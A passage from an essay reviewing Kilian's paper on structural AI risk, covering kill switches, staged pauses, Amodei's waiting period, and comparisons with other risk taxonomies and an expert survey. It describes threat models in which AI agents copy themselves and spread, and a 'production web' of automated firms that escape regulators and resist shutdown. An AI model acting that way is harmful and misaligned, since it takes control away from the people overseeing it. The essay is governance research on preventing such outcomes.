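Kilian's policy proposals do not depend on the index. He asks leaders to make their systems "antifragile", Nassim Taleb's word for things that improve under stress. His more modest, concrete suggestions include spare systems and backstops wherever AI connects important networks, so that one failure does not set off others. His example of such a chain of failures is the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged within minutes, partly because trading algorithms misread signals. For AI agents that might copy themselves and spread, he suggests kill switches and limited lifespans. These measures would contain damage, but an institution only improves under stress if someone studies the failure and changes the design.

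Kill switches may also reduce trust. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that a commitment made through an AI agent may be credible only if no human can cancel it. A state that keeps a kill switch is therefore safer from its own agent, but its rivals have less reason to rely on the agent's commitments. The added safety seems worth that loss of trust, at least where a mistake could be catastrophic.

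Kilian would also limit the use of AI in safety-critical systems and prohibit it in areas such as nuclear command and control and the early detection of attacks. He recognises that such an agreement would be hard to verify, and proposes starting with international norms. But his own history of submarine warfare shows how weak a norm can be, since every side abandoned the norm against unrestricted attacks after Germany broke it. A norm against AI in nuclear command would be even harder to maintain, because a rival could break it without anyone noticing.

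Kilian's remaining proposal is for staged pauses in AI development at chosen milestones, with more testing throughout. He prefers this to the general pause on training the largest AI systems that the Future of Life Institute called for in a 2023 open letter, because it would leave room for economic incentives and technological growth. He doesn't say what the milestones should be, how long a pause should last or who would enforce it.

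Dario Amodei (2026) makes a more specific proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Amodei runs Anthropic, a leading AI company, and also rejects a general pause. He outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the companies. The law would also set a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could make the period much longer. Eli Lifland (2026) quotes the passage on the waiting period in full in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

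Both Kilian and Amodei want to slow development in stages, but they would stop different things. Kilian's pause interrupts development so that people can test a system. Amodei's waiting period is meant to prevent AI systems from building their successors without human involvement or understanding. During it, a company could continue other research and use the new model for other purposes. OpenAI's proposal of the same day is closer to Kilian's. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), it would require companies to prove that their safeguards work before crossing the next capability threshold.

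A threshold of that kind requires somebody to decide whether the proof is good enough. Lifland thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment, but still wants governments to have the power to block dangerous models. A fixed wait needs less judgement because nobody has to decide when it ends, but someone still has to decide which models are "significantly" more capable.

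Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, also modelled how much time the wait would gain. If it began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about 2 months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version, which would delay the first by about 2 weeks and the second by about 4 if the company kept it up. Anthropic also put off the main training of its next model by six weeks, but in Lifland's model this gains only 2 or 3 days. The estimates are very uncertain, but a repeated wait should gain more than a single delay because it slows every round of AI improving AI, while a single delay leaves the rest of the research running.

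Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and says Anthropic is offering to slow down to 85.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, objects from the other direction, calling Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. As VandeHei and Allen report the argument, the rules impose fixed costs that a large company with a single family of models can absorb, but they would not work for the many small, customised models that businesses use.

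This is a serious objection to compulsory assessments and audits if they apply to everyone. It is weaker against the waiting period, which covers only companies that use a much more capable model to build frontier models. A firm that adapts a small model to answer customers' letters would not have to wait. The objection would be stronger if lawmakers set the threshold too low, or if the largest companies came to influence the agency that sets it. When Amodei faced a similar charge in August, he replied that the effect depends on what the regulation contains, and that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies (Fortune, 2026). Kilian's drivers help to explain the disagreement, since Amodei is mainly worried about incentives to rush and Sacks about the power of large companies. A rule could easily reduce one of these problems and make the other worse.

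Sacks has also argued that the companies can slow down without new rules. Saunders (2026) reports in *AIPolitics 29* that in September Sacks told Amodei to go ahead, since Anthropic and its competitors are the frontier. Anthropic's 14-day trial shows that a company can do a little by itself. It is much less clear that one company could wait 90 days after every model while its competitors did not, which is the usual reason for making a rule compulsory.

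### Restraint as a balancing loop

Both labelled loops in Kilian's diagram are reinforcing, so it has no labelled balancing loop to counteract change. His policies could add one. Faster AI progress causes more alarm (plus), more alarm leads to more restraint (plus), and more restraint slows progress (minus). The single minus link makes this a balancing loop. *Decoding the Black Box* similarly suggests regulatory feedback and regular audits as balancing loops for AI.

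A fixed wait of 60 days would impose the same delay however dangerous the models became, so it would not complete the balancing loop. The agency could complete it by lengthening the wait in response to evidence of danger. Kilian's staged pauses would work in the same way if bad test results made them longer.

Events in 2026 suggest that some of these links are much stronger than others, since alarm quickly led to promises but has so far led to little binding restraint. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for a slowdown in September, partly because AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since the summer. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House later that month, but by 2 December, VandeHei and Allen could find no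 new laws and no real enforcement.

Competition with China could also make a slowdown harder to sustain. If slowing down makes Americans afraid that China will catch up, that fear becomes a reason to end the slowdown. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, and therefore probably requires an international agreement. Amodei wants to work with China on safety while keeping the export controls on chips, and insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that restraint would last only while each country believed the other was also holding back.

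Even a company that campaigns for restraint may speed up the race. Anthropic tries to stay near the front so that its safety practices influence competitors, a strategy Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that this also induces the others to race towards superintelligence. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field, but thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy. He says other companies become much more interested in a safety practice after a few recruits tell them it was why they chose Anthropic. This supports the claim that good practices spread, but the strategy is justified only if those practices reduce the danger by more than the faster race increases it.

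## Comparison with other classifications, and the paper's reception

Suppose a company plans six months of safety testing for a new AI model, but stops after one month and releases it because it learns that a rival will launch a similar model next week. The model then causes serious harm. Kilian gives almost this case as an example of an antecedent structural cause. An analyst who follows him would ask what made the company hurry, and whether its release will now make the rival hurry too. Other classifications place the case in different categories, which draws attention to different remedies.

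### One rushed release under different schemes

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists a scheme with four headings: malicious use, AI races, organisational risks and rogue AIs. The rushed release fits best under AI races, which suggests looking for ways to let companies slow down together. But it could also be an organisational risk, if the managers had neglected safety for years and the rival's launch was only an excuse. An agreement between the two companies would then help much less. If the company had also neglected security and a thief stole the model, the case would involve malicious use too.

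These headings therefore overlap, as Kilian's do. They have the advantage of plain names, and the race has its own heading. Kilian's category also covers pressures that involve no race, such as the norm of open release.

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, sort harms to whole societies by who is accountable for them. They use a series of questions:

- Is one unified group, such as a company, mainly accountable for the technology? If not, the harm is Type 1, "diffusion of responsibility".
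- Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? If not, it is Type 2, "bigger than expected".
- Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? If not, it is Type 3, "worse than expected".
- Did they intend to harm anyone? If not, it is Type 4, "willful indifference".
- Were they acting for a state? If not, it is Type 5, criminal weaponization, and if so it is Type 6, state weaponization.

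If the harm is large enough to count, the first two questions don't settle how to classify the rushed release, because one company is accountable and presumably expected its model to matter. The classification then depends on what the company knew. If it honestly thought the last five months of testing were a formality, the harm is "worse than expected". If its engineers had warned of a serious danger, the harm is "willful indifference", which covers creators who allow widespread damage as a side effect of seeking profit or influence. That category includes the kind of reckless harm that Krueger thought both "accident" and "misuse" described badly.

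However, this analysis leaves out the pressure from the rival. A company that skipped its tests under that pressure gets the same label as one that skipped them out of laziness, if both knew the same things. This seems right for deciding whom to blame, but it is less helpful for preventing the next case, because another company may soon face the same pressure.

Critch and Russell cover structure mainly in Type 1, for which they cite Zwetsloot and Dafoe. Their example is the Flash Crash of 2010, which happened when many companies' trading algorithms interacted. The rushed release would fall under Type 1 only if several companies' models together caused the harm and no company was mainly accountable.

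Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's plan for avoiding severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They consider four areas of risk. In misuse, a user tells the AI to do harm. In misalignment, the AI knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend, and in mistakes it does so unknowingly. Structural risks are harms that arise from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems, and that could not have been prevented by changing only one person's conduct or one system's alignment or safety controls. This definition closely resembles the test that Allan Dafoe, a co-author of the paper, proposed with Zwetsloot in 2019.

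On this definition, whether the rushed release is structural depends on the rival. If the rival's model had the same flaw and would have done the same damage a week later, waiting would not have prevented the harm, and the risk is structural. If the rival's model was safe, waiting would have prevented the harm, which counts as a mistake or as misalignment. An analyst would therefore need to know a lot about the rival's model before classifying the harm from the company's own.

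A diagram in the DeepMind paper describes structural risks slightly differently, as cases where "no single agent is at fault". This could suggest that nobody did anything wrong, but if two companies recklessly release models with the same flaw, both are at fault even though neither could have prevented the harm alone. The definition based on prevention therefore seems better. A regulator can infer from it that restraining one company would not be enough, without having to decide whether either company deserves punishment.

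Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of their technical plan. They think each of these risks often needs its own solution, and that a developer cannot easily create the new norms or institutions required. Some of the technical work would still help. For example, if developers learn to train models towards any target they choose, regulators could require models to meet standards that are hard to state precisely.

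Shah and colleagues also leave out mistakes, partly because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and releasing a system in stages, can greatly reduce them. But competition led the company in the example to cut its testing short, even though the remedy was well known. The case falls between two areas that the plan excludes, which is perhaps the best argument for an approach like Kilian's. Shah and colleagues could reply that they never expected engineering to be enough. They call technical solutions only half of the picture, and want shared standards to prevent competition from driving safety down.

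They also say their four areas overlap and do not cover everything. When a case involves several areas, they suggest combining the remedies. Kilian's categories would work better if people used them this way too, easing the race as well as running the usual tests.

### How fully do the schemes describe a loop?

Critch and Russell think a taxonomy is useful only if it reveals new risks or suggests helpful interventions. They give the example of sorting harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number, which covers every case but is useless. Kilian's scheme sorts cases poorly, so its value depends largely on whether his feedback loops reveal new risks or suggest helpful interventions.

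Critch and Russell tell a story about a feedback loop that is more specific than most of the loops Kilian describes. Scientists release an algorithm that predicts facts about people from public and purchasable data, and employers use it to check whether applicants are likely to be arrested. Innocent people who resemble past offenders cannot find work, and some of them start to steal. The police use the same algorithm, so they investigate and arrest more unemployed people. News of the arrests reaches social media, the algorithm learns from it, and the people arrested find it even harder to get jobs.

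At each step of the loop, someone acts and has a reason to, and Critch and Russell cite research for the link from unemployment to crime. It is also clear where the loop could be broken, for example by stopping employers from using the predictions. Kilian's account of intelligence analysis is less clear about which decisions would change or how anyone would notice.

The extra detail can make a six-step story feel more likely than a vague one, even though each added step is another that might not happen. Kilian's diagrams are more general and could fit many different stories. His loops would be easier to test if he worked out at least one of them at this level of detail.

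A longer story by Critch and Russell describes a "production web". Companies start to use software that can do managers' jobs, and those that keep human managers fall behind. Automated firms in materials, construction, freight and manufacturing increasingly trade with one another, until they can operate without any outside companies. Regulators cannot follow their activities. By the time people realise that the firms are using up farmland and drinking water, they are too dependent on the firms to shut them down easily.

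This story is a clearer example of structural risk than the rushed release, because a company that refuses to automate only removes itself from the market. It also goes further than Kilian's worry about handing decisions to AI, because people lose control of the whole economy. The story works only if the automated firms can do without human workers and suppliers, so it is a warning about systems much more capable than those of 2023.

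For risks of this kind, Critch and Russell want new norms of behaviour and regulators who can act early. They compare the problem to lead in food. Nobody can notice the lead in a single meal, but small amounts build up and can damage mental health across a society, so a regulator has to test for it. The comparison works well for slow, widespread harms but less well for a race between states, which have no regulator above them.

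### How experts rated the nearest risks

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks and sorts most of them into 24 kinds. Its entry for competitive dynamics covers developers or states that race for advantage and so become more likely to release unsafe systems, which is almost exactly the rushed release Kilian describes. His other concerns are closest to the entries for power centralisation, governance failure and multi-agent risks.

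More than three-quarters of the frameworks discuss social, economic or environmental harm, but fewer address how risks interact. Only 7% include multi-agent risks, and Slattery and colleagues found that few explain how harm can arise from people and AI systems together. They acknowledge that their own repository does not capture interactions between risks either. Kilian's emphasis on interactions therefore addresses a gap in existing work.

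Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate the 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer the same questions over several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers between rounds. 214 experts completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy.

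The experts considered a business-as-usual scenario, in which organisations and governments take no additional measures against AI risks, and a pragmatic-mitigations scenario, in which they make sensible and cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The table compares the two structural risks closest to Kilian's concerns with the two risks the experts thought most likely to end in catastrophe.

| Risk | Mean severity out of 5, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
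|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |

These ratings do not support Kilian's claim that structural forces are a more pressing challenge than accidents and bad actors. Competitive dynamics and weapons have the same mean severity, and the experts thought weapons were somewhat more likely to cause a catastrophe. The ratings don't support the opposite ranking either, because the 95% confidence intervals are wide (12.0% to 21.6% for competitive dynamics and 15.1% to 27.5% for weapons). The same harm could also belong under both headings.

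Between the two scenarios, mitigations reduce the experts' estimated chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics by about 10 percentage points, but from power centralisation by only about 7. Power centralisation fell less even though it started higher, and Saeri and colleagues point out that risks with higher ratings have more room to fall. Perhaps the experts think it is easier to slow a race than to reverse a concentration of power. One of them wrote that the organisations developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, which creates "self-reinforcing dynamics".

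But the low figure for competitive dynamics may be too optimistic. The mitigation scenario assumes that organisations and governments make sensible efforts, and a race is one of the main reasons they might not. The experts estimated how much danger would remain if everyone made the effort, but not how likely that was. They may also have imagined quite different policies, since Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the scenario's description short.

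The absolute figures are probably too high. Some of the experts nominated themselves, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The definition of catastrophe is broad, covering events as different as a loss of $100 billion and a million deaths. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk, so the rows of the table come from partly different groups.

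The study supports Kilian in a more limited way. In their written reasons, experts mentioned race pressures and the advantages of moving first, and said some risks persist because of feedback between commercial and political power. This shows that other specialists find such loops plausible. The study doesn't measure the loops, and because the experts rated each risk separately, it cannot show how much one risk increases another.

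### Reception

The paper has received little visible attention. In July 2024, a few weeks after Kilian posted the first version, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #38* linked to it in one line of a technical reading list. A reader commented that it was "very relevant" to their research on systemic risks from general-purpose AI.

Chin, a researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, cites the paper alongside Zwetsloot and Dafoe's work when discussing how risks develop. Chin describes catastrophic risks along seven dimensions, one of which is linearity. In a linear risk, one step leads to the next, while a non-linear risk involves feedback loops or cascading failures. For instance, a small disruption to a supply chain might bring down the whole system. Chin notes that people often call non-linear risks structural, but in this passage uses only Kilian's term and not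 his three categories.

Chin also defines structural risk more narrowly than Kilian does. Chin classifies the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as linear, because AI helps an attacker who then does the damage directly. Kilian counts the use of AI to design a biological weapon as structural, so the two would classify this case differently even if they agreed on all the facts.

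Chin's approach could help with the overlap between Kilian's categories. Another of Chin's seven dimensions separates direct effects from second-order ones, such as political instability after AI causes mass unemployment. Many of Kilian's antecedent AI system causes work through second-order effects, while his feedback loops are non-linear. Since these are separate dimensions, an analyst can record a risk as both second-order and non-linear instead of choosing one category.

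As of early December 2026, no other published work appears to criticize Kilian's paper directly or apply his three categories. This is only weak evidence that researchers have ignored the categories, because a search for the paper's title can easily miss works that cite it only in their references.
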